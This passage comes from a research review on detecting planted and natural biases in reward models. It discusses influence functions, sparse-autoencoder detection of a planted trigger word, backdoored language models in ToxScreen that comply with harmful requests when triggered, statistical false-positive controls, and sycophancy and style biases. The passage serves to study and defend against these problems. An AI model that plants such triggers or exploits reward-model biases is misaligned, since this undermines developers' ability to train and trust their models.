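Correcting the labels had a similar limit. Reversing the 6.56% of labels with the highest influence raised accuracy on comparisons won by the shorter response from 49.9% to 59.4%, slightly above the clean twin's 58.5%. Reversing 50% more labels raised it to 64.1%, but accuracy on comparisons won by the longer response had by then fallen from 44.9% to 38.1%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the extra corrections mostly pushed the model towards short responses.

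Approximations that need less compute might find fewer of the harmful labels. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports that comparing gradients directly, without H⁻¹, was better at finding helpful training examples but possibly worse at finding harmful ones. That result comes from one small dataset with natural labelling errors.

### Sparse autoencoders and a planted trigger

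Movva and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to embeddings, but they can also split a reward model's internal activations into separate features. The autoencoder rebuilds the activations from a large dictionary of features, each of which tends to respond to something a person can recognise, such as a refusal or a list.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) includes a public reward model with a planted bias, which other researchers had trained to reverse its preferences when a trigger word is present. The study's researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations from a middle layer. For each comparison, they averaged each feature over each response and took the difference between the two responses. They then trained a small classifier on these differences to tell comparisons with the trigger from the same comparisons without it. In every triggered example,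 the trigger had reversed a correct preference.

The researchers ran the same test on phrases added to the responses, such as a claim that an answer is safe, and on GPT-4o paraphrases chosen because they reversed the preference. These exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. The table gives results for the model with the trigger on hh-rlhf comparisons. Its last two columns show how often the correct preference returned when the researchers suppressed 200 features, either the 200 that the change had activated most or 200 chosen at random.

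| Change to the text | Detected from raw activations | Detected from autoencoder features | Restored, selected features | Restored, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | 54.3% | 92.7% | 95.1% | 14.1% |
| Added phrases | 73.6% | 98.2% | 50.4% | 27.0% |
| Paraphrase | 51.4% | 92.7% | 35.4% | 34.8% |

Guessing would detect 50%. A simpler classifier on the raw activations did about as well as guessing with the trigger (53.3%), and one that used the activations' principal components, the directions in which they vary most, detected only 34.5%. The study concludes that the advantage comes from the sparse features themselves.

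The detection results only partly support that. An accuracy of 34.5% is well below chance, possibly because of how the researchers split the data. Each comparison appears both with and without the trigger, so a random split often puts one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. If the two copies have nearly the same activations, a classifier that has memorised the training copy will give the test copy the same label, which is wrong. This would lower the results for raw activations too. On comparisons from another dataset, TruthfulQA, raw activations detected the trigger 88.7% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the autoencoder.

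The two methods also average at different stages. The autoencoder method finds features at each token and then averages them, so a brief spike in one feature can remain visible in the average. Averaging the raw activations first could hide the spike. Running the same classifier on a random dictionary of 16,384 features would show how much of the gain comes from this difference.

The suppression test is more convincing because suppressing random features restored few of the preferences that the trigger had reversed. The selected features must therefore account for much of the trigger's effect.

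These results don't show that the method could discover an unknown trigger. The classifier learns from examples that contain the trigger, and anyone with those examples could search the text for the word they share. Testing the classifier on a clean twin would show whether it detects the bias or just an unusual word. The study did not test a trigger that was missing from the training examples, but it tested new versions of the other changes on a different reward model. Accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1% for new phrases and from 94.6% to 72.5% for paraphrases by another language model. Some of the original success with paraphrases may therefore have come from recognising GPT-4o's style.

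Autoencoders have done worse without labelled examples. Szablewski and colleagues planted quirks in language models, found little valid signal about them from autoencoders, and left the autoencoders out of their main results.

### Putting a name to an internal feature

An autoencoder numbers its features but doesn't describe them. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, show one way to find out what they respond to. They ranked the features of a reward model by

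s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are a feature's total activation on chosen and rejected responses, and C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. GPT-4o then read texts that activated the top features and rated how relevant each feature was to safety. On 500 randomly chosen features, its ratings matched people's exactly more than 80% of the time.

This procedure could in principle find a marker that nobody had suspected. Suppose experimenters planted the marker with an 80/20 insertion, and one feature responds only to the marker. If that feature is as active overall as the average feature, s is 0.30, which is high compared with the 0.59 of the top feature in Shi and colleagues' reward model. If the marker is rarer and the feature is a tenth as active, s falls to 0.055, and the feature could easily be missed among thousands of others.

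Shi and colleagues were interested in safety, so they kept only the features to which GPT-4o gave the top rating. They wanted to remove patterns that distinguish chosen from rejected responses for reasons unrelated to safety. A planted marker is such a pattern, so anyone looking for one would have to keep those features and discard the ones that distinguish the responses for a good reason.

Other work on reward model internals starts from known biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) looks for neurons whose activity rises or falls with features on a list, and *SteerRM* (2026) uses autoencoders to reduce formatting and style biases. Ng and colleagues checked their split representation against the planted phrase by also training a reward model on the part that may depend on the phrase. That model was much less accurate in the worst case and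 more biased, so the split had worked at least partly. But the representation comes from a separate encoder, so the result doesn't show where an ordinary reward model stores a bias.

### No known bias for reward-lens yet

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a library of tools for looking inside reward models. Most reward models compute the score as r = w · h + b, where h is the final internal state and w is a fixed list of weights. Each layer adds to h, so attribution multiplies each addition by w to get that layer's contribution to the score. Patching runs the model on one of two responses, replaces one component's output with its output on the other response, and measures how much the score changes.

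Attribution and patching gave different results when Nadaf compared them on two leading reward models. In one comparison, attribution assigned 5.60 points to a component in the last layer, but patching that component had almost no effect. Patching a component in the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points. Over 64 components, the average rank correlation between the methods was −0.256 for one reward model and −0.027 for the other. These averages cover only three comparisons per model, but they are a good reason not to treat attribution as a measure of cause.

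Nadaf did not test *reward-lens* on a planted bias. The bias checks used one to three response pairs per feature, too few to support much of a conclusion about any reward model. Sample output on the library's package page shows Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 favouring length, confidence and formatting, but in Nadaf's experiments the same model penalised all three. The sample is probably only an illustration, but testing the library on a reward model with a known preference for length would show whether it reports the direction of a bias correctly.

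An experimenter could also test how well the library predicts the size of a bias. The library can estimate an autoencoder feature's contribution to the score as f × (w · d), where f is how active the feature is and d is its direction in the network. If a marker's feature has an activity of 2.0 and w · d is 0.4, the predicted bonus is 0.8 points, which could be compared with a reference effect of, say, 1.0. The formula is less reliable for earlier layers, because later layers change the signal before it reaches the score. Nadaf lists the autoencoder analysis as future work, along with a test that would leave one aspect of quality out of a reward model's evaluation and check whether the library predicts which aspect a language model will exploit.

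Later work has planted many more behaviours, but in language models. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with planted triggers, and scores detection methods on whether they recover the trigger. It assumes that the inspector has the weights but neither the training data nor a clean reference model. Apparently no one has built a similar collection of reward models.

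### Compared with methods that use only scores

| Method | What it needs | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting test or regression | Scores and a list of features | Points for each feature |
| Search method | Scores | Biases described in words |
| Influence function | Weights, training comparisons, and a validation set chosen for the suspected bias | A ranking of training comparisons |
| Autoencoder with a classifier | Weights, and examples with and without the marker | Which comparisons contain the marker |

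Developers can use all four methods on their own reward models. An outsider who has downloaded a model can use influence functions only if the developers also published the training data. If the model is available only through an interface that returns scores, an outsider can't use the last two methods.

Access to training data and model internals has not yet made it easier to name a bias. Someone still has to read the comparisons that an influence function ranks highest and work out what they have in common. Min and colleagues print four top-ranked comparisons for length. Three had corrupted labels, and the winning response was long in all four. A reader might guess the bias from these, but the researchers had already chosen a validation set for length. The autoencoder study comes closer to naming a bias, because its method highlights the tokens that contribute most to the suspicious features.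 In the printed examples, the method picks out the trigger and the added phrases, but its results for paraphrases are unclear.

*Diff Mining* (2026) identifies planted content more directly by listing the tokens that a language model became more or less likely to write after training. For the model trained on 52 false beliefs about reward models, the list includes "Liter", which matches a belief that reward models prefer units written out in full. A reward model returns a number instead of token probabilities, so the method cannot be applied to one directly.

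Influence functions can work on biases that aren't a single token, such as length and sycophancy, though they did worse on sycophancy. The autoencoder detected paraphrases as often as the trigger word, but suppressing the selected features reversed only the trigger word's effect. On paraphrases, it did no better than suppressing random features. Internal methods are least needed for single-token markers, because a script could insert each of 50,000 words into 20 responses and record the changes in score. This takes about a million scores and no access to the weights. There is no similar list of candidates to try for sycophancy, so an internal method that could find it without being told what to look for would be much more useful.

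## How often diagnostics report biases that are not there

A script that tests each of 50,000 words for an effect on the reward model's score will flag about 2,500 words that have no effect, at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. These chance results are false positives in the strictest sense. Researchers also use the term for two kinds of report about real effects. One is a misattributed effect, where a different feature from the one reported changes the score. The other is a natural bias, which the experimenters did not plant. Collecting more data does not get rid of these two kinds, because they are not due to chance.

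### Telling them apart

In this invented example, experimenters planted a preference for "Good question" in a reward model, and a rewriting test also reported three other features as biases. The experimenters repeated the test on new responses, then ran it on a matching model without the planted preference.

| Reported feature | First test | New responses | Clean twin | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
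| Names a city | +0.25 | +0.02 | −0.01 | Chance |
| Has a friendly tone | +0.31 | +0.29 | +0.01 | The rewriter often adds "Good question" |
| Contains a numbered list | +0.60 | +0.58 | +0.57 | Natural bias |

Testing on new responses exposes the chance result, but the effects of the friendly tone and the list both appear again, so this test doesn't separate them. Testing the clean twin does, because it has no preference for "Good question". The effect of the friendly tone disappears in the twin, while the effect of the list remains.

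A script could insert lists into responses and confirm that they raise the score, but it couldn't show where the preference came from. If the marker often appeared next to lists in the corrupted pairs, the planting may have taught the reward model to favour both. Checking whether the model would have favoured lists anyway requires a comparison with one trained without the planted bias.

If a rewriter incidentally improves the text, the bias estimate rises in both the model and its twin, just as it would with a natural bias. Comparing the two models can't distinguish these causes, so experimenters still need a scripted edit or a paraphrase comparison to rule out incidental improvements.

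### Preferences that come from the base model

A reward model can have preferences that its preference data does not explain, so searching that data for anything that could have taught it a bias cannot replace a twin. Christian and colleagues had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama language models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about love and relationships higher.

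The researchers then trained their own reward models from both families, using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Mitigating the gap took around 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then, reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two.

Experiments with planted biases often use much less data. Min and colleagues, for example, trained on 15,000 comparisons, so their reward models probably kept many of the preferences of the language model they started from. If a diagnostic reports that a planted model built on Llama favours words about success, comparing it with a clean model built on Gemma could wrongly suggest that the planting caused this. Most of this evidence comes from one-word answers, though, so it is less clear how much inherited preferences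 affect the scores of full responses.

### Fifty tests at once

Suppose a diagnostic tests 50 inert features, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The expected number of false alarms is 50 × 0.05 = 2.5. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/50 = 0.001. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. However, the diagnostic also misses more real biases. If a bias is three times as large as the standard error of its estimate, an uncorrected test detects it 85% of the time and the corrected test only 39% of the time. Getting back to 85% would take about twice as many responses.

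The Benjamini–Hochberg correction allows some false reports but limits their expected share of all reports. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with a limit of k × 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. It then finds the largest p-value within its limit and reports that feature and every feature with a smaller p-value. The table shows the seven smallest p-values from an invented set of 50 tests; the other 43 are all above 0.05.

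| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Reported with Bonferroni? | Reported with Benjamini–Hochberg? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.002 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.0034 | 0.003 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.0036 | 0.004 | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.0046 | 0.005 | no | yes |
| 6 | 0.0110 | 0.006 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.0300 | 0.007 | no | no |

The third feature counts even though its p-value is above its own limit, because the fifth feature's p-value is within its limit. If the tests are independent, the false discovery proportion averages at most 5% over many such studies. This correction suits a first list of suspected biases, while Bonferroni makes more sense if each report leads to expensive retraining.

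Neither correction helps with misattributed effects, and more data makes the test more likely to flag them because it gets better at detecting the rewriter's incidental edits. Suppose these edits add 0.1 points to every response's score, and changes in score have a standard deviation of 1 point. Without a correction, a test on 100 responses will flag 17% of inert features, a test on 1,000 will flag 89%, and one on 10,000 will flag practically all of them. Even with the Bonferroni threshold for 50 tests, a test on 1,000 responses will flag 45%.

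### Requiring a minimum effect

One remedy is to ignore effects too small to matter. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model becomes less confident in the better of two responses after a change such as added quotation marks in the prompt or a different style in the responses. It reports a weakness only if the drop in confidence is both statistically significant and larger than a chosen minimum.

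The p-value comes from a sign-flip test, which calculates the change in confidence for each pair and then randomly flips the signs of these changes many times. If the alteration had no systematic effect, flipping the signs should make no difference on average. With B random flips, of which c give a result at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). The added 1 prevents a p-value of zero, which would pass any correction for multiple tests. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(B + 1), so B has to be large enough for the test to reach the corrected threshold. For ten tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005, which is below the minimum of 0.01 with 99 flips but above the minimum of 0.001 with 999.

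Zang and colleagues test ten kinds of change, so without a correction, a reward model that none of the changes affected would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. They use a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg correction that accounts for groups among the tests. They designed it to limit false discoveries without losing too much ability to find real weaknesses.

A negligible planted bias can exceed Zang and colleagues' minimum effect size, because they divide the average change in score by the standard deviation of the changes. If a marker adds exactly 0.01 points to every score, the standard deviation is zero and the ratio is infinite. Setting the minimum in points would avoid this.

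### Five seeds are not five samples

Corrections for multiple testing assume that each p-value is correct. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) shows how inaccurate p-values can be. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a language model's activations, here to test whether they contain information about a person's gender, race, religion or age. To measure the false-positive rate, Hai and Li replaced the activations with random noise and left the rest of their procedure unchanged, so every detection was false.

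They ran each probe with five random seeds, each of which split the same sample differently into training and test sets. An earlier version of their analysis treated the five results as independent and gave false positives 22–37% of the time, compared with a nominal rate of 5%.

Treating the five seeds as independent explains most of the excess false positives. The average of five independent results varies less than a single result by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, so the test used a threshold lower by the same factor. But if the five results are nearly the same, their average varies about as much as one of them, and the false-positive rate rises to 23%. The splitting procedure also made the results more variable than the standard formula assumes. When Hai and Li stopped treating the seeds as independent, the rate fell to 6.7–10%. Raising the assumed standard deviation by 40% brought the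 rate to 5% or less in every realistic setting they tested.

It would be easy to make the same mistake with a reward model, for example by labelling the features of 500 responses with five different seeds and counting the results as 2,500 independent responses. For a regression, experimenters can run a similar check by shuffling the scores among the responses to each prompt and repeating the whole analysis, including any step that selects features. Any bias the analysis then reports is due to chance. Shuffling can't detect misattributed effects, because it removes the real effects too.

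### How 17 candidates fared on new prompts

Multiple testing is a severe problem for search methods because they consider so many features. Wang and colleagues considered 320 candidates per topic, but used separate prompts for the search, the validation and the final test. A feature that did well by luck in the search therefore had no advantage in validation, and the Bonferroni correction needed to count only the candidates that reached validation.

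The validation may still have been more lenient than it looks, because it pooled the results of three rewriters working on the same responses. In the final test data, the score changes from any two rewriters were correlated at just over 0.5. If the correlation was similar in the validation, and the test treated the three versions of a response as separate observations, the actual false-positive rate before the correction would have been about 12%, not the nominal 5%.

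The final test avoided this problem by calculating a separate p-value for each rewriter. The researchers doubled the median of the three p-values, multiplied it by 17 (the number of candidates), and required the result to be below 0.01. At least two of the three p-values therefore had to be below about 0.0003.

Of the 17 candidates, 13 passed this test for the reward model, including 10 that also passed it for the language model judge. Not all seven failures are false positives. Three of them clearly raised the reward model's score, but the judge did not clearly disfavor them. The other four failed the test for the reward model, although the estimates from all three rewriters were positive for each. For example, adding a "Notes" section to the documentation in Python code raised the score by 0.77, 0.56 and 0.26 points, depending on the rewriter. This may well be a real effect that was too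 small to pass such a strict test.

Large disagreements between rewriters are a better reason for suspicion. For one candidate, the use of long, multi-sentence bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos, the three rewriters gave estimates of +6.37, +0.27 and +0.99 points. The first rewriter may have added useful detail as well as length, in which case most of its estimate is wrongly attributed to the bullet points' length. That candidate failed the test, but another on which the rewriters disagreed passed. Encouraging believers in a conspiracy theory to gather evidence raised the score by 1.73 and 2.08 points with two rewriters and lowered it by 0.17 with the third. The test allows one rewriter to disagree, so a pass does not prove that the named feature caused the effect.

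Checking a real bias on the wrong prompts can also make it look false. The pipeline found that the reward model preferred triple spaces in answers about politics. When Wang and colleagues measured this preference on all 20 topics, it ranged from +2.37 points for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails and averaged only about +0.07. Someone who checked the report on an even mix of topics would find almost no effect and might dismiss the report, even though the effect was large in many of the topics.

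### Tests in which nothing should turn up

The most direct way to look for false positives is to run a method where it should find nothing, as Reber and colleagues did with features whose true effect they expected to be near zero. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) did this for text classifiers. Its method has a language model propose surface patterns, such as the presence of certain words, and write each as a short piece of code. The method keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and again in held-out data. It then edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the meaning, and measures whether the classifier becomes less likely to give the associated label.

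In each of two sets of film reviews, the method's first stages found ten word patterns strongly associated with positive or negative labels. Thirteen of these appeared often enough to test on the classifier, and the method reported that the classifier exploited none of them. The average drop in probability was 0.3 percentage points for one dataset and 0.7 for the other. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because words like these express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. If an edit removes one such word but keeps the sentiment, the prediction should stay the same.

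Finding no false positives in 13 tests is reassuring, but 13 tests are too few to show that false positives are rare. A method with a 5% false-positive rate would produce none in 13 tests about half the time, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 21%. The researchers also used only one classifier architecture and one seed.

Their other experiments show how much the editing stage matters. In a task where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, the first stages selected ten patterns. One classifier relied on nine and another on six. For one pattern, the odds of the associated label were ten times as high when the pattern was present, but neither classifier used it. On a dataset of online comments, all ten selected patterns seemed to matter when the edits could remove several at once. When each edit had to remove one pattern and leave the others, one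 of the ten failed the test for one classifier. Some of its apparent effect must have come from the patterns removed with it.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first stages on RewardBench 2, a set of preference data for testing reward models. They didn't test a reward model on it, but they describe the results as known reward model biases. In the safety questions, for example, apologetic refusals were very strongly associated with preferred responses. Refusing is often the right answer to such questions, so this result doesn't show that any reward model is biased.

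*ToxScreen* provides roughly 800 language models with planted triggers, and a matched clean control for every configuration. One of its tests inserts about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, into around 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appears. Any token other than the trigger with a high rate counts as a false positive.

With 24,000 candidates, some harmless tokens will do well by luck. If each had a 5% chance of producing the behaviour on any prompt, the best would typically succeed on about 20 of the 150 prompts, or 13%. *ToxScreen* therefore counts the trigger as found only if its rate stands out from those of the other tokens. The trigger's rate stood out wherever the planted behaviour worked reliably. This shows that the ranking can separate a trigger from random tokens when the trigger is already among the candidates.

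Three methods that use the model's gradients to search for a trigger never found it, but they did find other strings that made the models comply with harmful requests. Those strings are false positives if the aim is to recover the trigger, though they do change the model's behaviour. They might exploit a weakness that existed before the planting, or one that the planting created, since many of the models also became easier to manipulate in general. Testing the same strings on the clean controls would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers report that analysing the models' weights let them filter out many such strings and substantially reduce false detections, which would help an inspector who has no clean control.

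### A keyword that came with better answers

*Alignment Tampering* gives an example of a misattributed effect in reward models. The preference data came from a language model whose better responses tended to contain the keyword "AI". A language model annotator ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two responses had similar content, the annotator chose the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time.

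The researchers trained a reward model on this data and tested it on 1,000 pairs of responses written to have similar content, one with the keyword and one without. It scored the version with the keyword higher in 76.9% of pairs. They also tested four leading reward models that other developers had trained on other data, and all four usually scored the version without the keyword higher. But on ordinary responses sampled from the original language model, all four gave higher average scores to those that contained the keyword. The table shows the average score with the keyword minus the average score without it. The models use different scales, so the sizes of these differences are comparable only within a row.

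| Reward model | Preferred the keyword in matched pairs | Difference in matched pairs | Difference in ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the skewed data | 76.9% | +0.61 | +8.48 |
| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | −4.52 | +31.06 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | 12.9% | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | 30.3% | −0.36 | +1.02 |

A diagnostic that only compared the average scores of sampled responses with and without the keyword would report a bias towards the keyword in all five models. For the outside models, it would get even the direction of the effect wrong. These models gave responses with the keyword higher scores because those responses were better. For the model trained on the skewed data, the diagnostic would get the direction right but overestimate the effect about fourteenfold.

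A regression on the preference labels could go wrong in the same way. When only one response in a training pair contained the keyword, that response won 99.7% of the time, a log-odds of 5.8. A regression that left out quality would attribute all of this to the keyword, although the reward model added only about 0.6 points for it in matched pairs.

The instructions for writing the matched pairs asked for frequent use of the keyword, which probably made some responses clumsy. If so, an unbiased reward model would prefer the response with the keyword in fewer than half of the pairs, and 76.9% understates how much the training changed the model. A clean twin could provide the right baseline, but the four outside models can't, because they differ in their base models and training data.

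The false report about the outside models would still be a useful warning. When the researchers used those models to pick the best of several sampled responses, the keyword became more common as the number of samples grew. One would therefore be right to expect a language model trained on these scores to use the keyword more, but training the reward models to penalize it would not address the cause of the increase.

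The researchers also tested a way to identify the prompts that set off the language model's use of the keyword. The method flagged 50 of 200 prompts, 22 of them correctly and 28 (56%) wrongly. The paper reports this 56% as the false-positive rate, but it is the false discovery proportion. The paper's other figures imply that about 161 prompts did not set off the behaviour, so the false-positive rate was about 17% (28 of 161). At the threshold of 0.01, chance alone would flag about two prompts in 200, and the method flagged exactly two when the researchers ran it on an ordinary language model. Most of the 28 mistakes must therefore have another cause, and the researchers suggest that the method was picking up ordinary differences in quality between responses.

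## Whether planted biases resemble those that arise naturally

Most planted biases are simpler than most natural ones. Experimenters usually choose a fixed phrase, put it in a large share of the training pairs and reward it equally on every prompt. Natural biases often vary with the prompt and overlap with things people value, such as a keyword that tended to appear in better answers. But some natural biases are as simple as any planted marker. These differences matter only if they change how well a diagnostic works, and most evidence on that comes from language models rather than reward models.

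### Strength

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five natural biases: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They rewrote responses to exaggerate each feature and counted how often models preferred the exaggerated version. Models did so 89.5% of the time for lists and 60.1% for length. On a similar measure, the preference for bold text that Zhang and colleagues planted ranged from 61% to 88%, so planted and natural biases can be about equally strong by this standard.

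Wang and colleagues measured how many points seven formatting features are worth in Skywork-V2-8B, the leading reward model they searched for biases, because win rates don't show this. They used 512 prompts from a broad mix of datasets and 64 requests for how-to guides. The table gives the average change in score when a language model added each feature.

| Feature added | Broad mix of prompts | How-to prompts |
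|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| Lists | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Affirmative opening | −0.48 | −0.86 |
| Italics | −0.60 | −0.74 |
| Links | −0.84 | −0.10 |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Emojis | −2.20 | −1.48 |

An 80/20 insertion has a predicted effect of 1.39 points, well within this range. However, reward models score on different scales. On RewardBench 2, the average gap between good and bad responses was 10.68 points for one reward model that Fein and colleagues tested and 2.81 for another. A bonus of 1.39 points is 13% of the gap in the first model and 49% in the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 10.68 points would mean odds of more than 40,000 to one in favor of the good response, yet that reward model picked the right response only 85% of the time. Its scores are too spread out to be read as odds. Experimenters who want a planted bias of realistic strength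 should therefore compare its effect with the typical gap between good and bad responses in the same model.

### Frequency and dependence on the prompt

If a script inserts a marker into one response of every training pair, half of all training responses contain it. Natural biases can involve much rarer features. Of Wang and colleagues' 17 final candidates, the most common was praise for the user's vigilance in answers about conspiracy theories, which appeared in 33% of sampled responses. Eight of the others appeared in at most 2%.

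A bias is harder to find with a regression when its marker is rare. Suppose other factors give the scores a standard deviation of 2 points. With 1,000 responses, the 95% margin for the marker's effect is about ±0.25 points if half of the responses contain the marker, but ±0.89 if only 2% do. A rewriting test avoids this problem because it adds the marker to every response. Testing only common markers would therefore overstate how well regressions compare with rewriting tests.

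The formatting results also show how much a natural preference can vary between prompts. The effect of lists changed most, by 2.28 points, and the effect of italics changed least, by 0.14, with a median change of 0.65 across the seven features. A constant bonus added to the score would have the same effect in both columns. A bias planted through training data could vary more, but experimenters seldom design it to.

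An average near zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. The 0.02 for lists might mean that lists barely change the reward model's scores on most prompts, or that they raise scores on some prompts and lower them on others.

### Overlap with quality

Nobody has reason to reward an arbitrary marker such as a semicolon, so its whole effect on the reward is a mistake, whereas the effect of a natural bias is often only partly a mistake. People preferred lists, which the reward models also scored higher, and a list may well be the better format for how-to prompts. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's. These averages are good evidence of bias in general, but they don't show exceptions such as lists.

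Sycophancy poses a problem for diagnostics that arbitrary markers do not. The reward models preferred the more sycophantic response slightly less often than people did, so a diagnostic that compared only these overall rates would report no excess preference. But the reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs. People chose the sycophantic response about half the time, and two independent judges who each did so would disagree on 50% of pairs. The reward models apparently rewarded sycophancy about as often as people did, but largely on different pairs. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the human judgments, since each was a majority vote of three people.

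A diagnostic succeeds on a planted semicolon bias if it estimates the average effect correctly. For sycophancy, it would also have to show where the reward model's preference differs from people's.

### Simple and complex biases

Fein and colleagues divide natural biases by how easily a small change inside the reward model removes them. For each bias, they collected texts with and without the feature, such as padded and concise versions of the same correct answer. They averaged the reward model's final internal states for each group and took the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p in the network. They then replaced each internal state h with

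h − (p · h)p,

which deletes whatever part of h lies along that direction.

This worked reasonably well for length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list, which the researchers call low-complexity biases. Before the change, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. Afterwards, the average drop was about zero. One reward model had picked the correct answer to school mathematics problems 81.2% of the time when that answer was concise but only 56.2% when it was padded. The change raised its accuracy to 75.5% when the correct answer was padded and barely affected its accuracy when the answer was concise.

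Deleting the sycophancy direction worked poorly. On one set of questions, a user's wrong suggestion misled the reward model Skywork-Qwen-8B on 36.5% of the questions it could otherwise answer. The deletion lowered this to 16.0%, but it also lowered the share of the model's mistakes that a correct suggestion fixed, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For another reward model, on mathematics questions, both figures got worse. The direction apparently carries useful information as well as agreement with the user, so deleting it removes both.

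The researchers also classify a preference for the writing style of particular language models as complex. They measured how typical each response was of one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.37 for one pair of models.

To support the division, they trained a simple classifier to recognise each feature from the internal states, then deleted the direction it had used and trained a new classifier. For length, the AUC (where 0.5 is guessing) began at 0.84–1.00 and fell to 0.51–0.77. For sycophancy, it began at only 0.49–0.77. These tests are not really comparable, because the length classifier had to distinguish long answers from short ones, while the sycophancy classifier had to distinguish agreement with a wrong claim from agreement with a right one, which requires information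 about the correct answer. For writing style, the AUC began at 0.66–0.85 and fell to 0.53–0.62, much as it did for answer position, which the researchers call simple. The failed attempt to remove sycophancy is better evidence for the division than these scores.

A planted phrase probably belongs with the simple biases, which experimenters could check by deleting its direction in the same way. If the reference effect disappears and the reward model otherwise works as before, the planted bias is a reasonable stand-in for length or uncertainty biases, but probably a poor one for sycophancy.

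### A natural bias that looks planted

Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spaces between words has most of the properties of a planted marker. A script can insert, remove and detect the spaces exactly, none of the sampled responses contained them, and nobody has reason to want them. On questions about politics, they added 1.00 to 1.27 points to the reward, depending on the rewriter, while the language model judge chose the version with triple spaces only 2% of the time. No one knows where the preference came from, but it shows that a bias nobody planted can look as artificial as a planted one.

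The main difference is that the effect of triple spaces changes direction between topics. Of the 20 topics that Wang and colleagues tested, the average effect was positive for 13 and negative for 7. The overall average was near zero, but the standard deviation between topics was about 1.6 points. Triple spaces lowered the reward model's scores for code, web pages and workplace emails, where layout matters, but also for short explanations of science, where there is no obvious reason for a penalty.

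Two more of the 17 candidates are fixed strings, a closing "Hope this helps!" and an opening sentence that promises analysis free of political bias. The expression of uncertainty that Fein and colleagues tested is also a fixed string. A marker therefore isn't unrealistic just because a script can handle it.

However, such markers make rewriting tests look more reliable. For the three fixed strings, the estimates from Wang and colleagues' three rewriters differed by at most 0.27 points. For the other 14 candidates, the median difference between the highest and lowest estimate was about 1.4 points. A language model has little freedom in how it adds "Hope this helps!", but it can use "cognitive psychology vocabulary" in many ways, and the reward model may respond differently to each. A rewriting test that does well on a planted phrase could still be imprecise for most natural biases.

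### Does the construction change the verdict?

These differences would matter less if diagnostics worked equally well on every kind of planted model. The best evidence on whether they do comes from model organisms. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace compared organisms made with supervised finetuning, which trains a language model to reproduce example responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on preference pairs.

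Wang, Bau and Wallace started with 80 published model organisms that other researchers had made with supervised finetuning. Each decides whether to buy a car by applying a hidden rule to a list of the car's properties. They retrained all 80 with DPO, using the same rules and the same original language model, and compared both versions with that original.

The supervised versions kept 85.7% of the original's score for chat quality. They scored only 46.7% for the naturalness of their reasoning, where 100% means that a language model judge cannot tell their worked solutions to mathematics problems from the original's. DPO retraining significantly improved both scores. Part of the damage to the supervised versions came from training them to answer with a single "yes" or "no". When someone asks one of these models to explain its decision, it may give no reason, which makes its rule harder to discover.

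Wang, Bau and Wallace then tested nine interpretability tools on both versions. One was the logit lens, which takes a network's activations at an intermediate layer and applies the final step that normally turns the last layer's output into word probabilities. This gives a list of the words that seem most probable partway through the network's calculation. If those words include "mileage", for example, the hidden rule may involve mileage.

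The logit lens improved most on the organisms whose general abilities improved most. Changes in the quality scores explained an extra 25% of the variation in how much the tool's recovery of the rule improved or worsened (ΔR² = 0.25). The researchers found a similar link in 19 organisms from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, where the logit lens's success had a rank correlation of +0.76 with scores on MMLU (a test of general knowledge), +0.61 with chat quality and +0.58 with the naturalness of reasoning.

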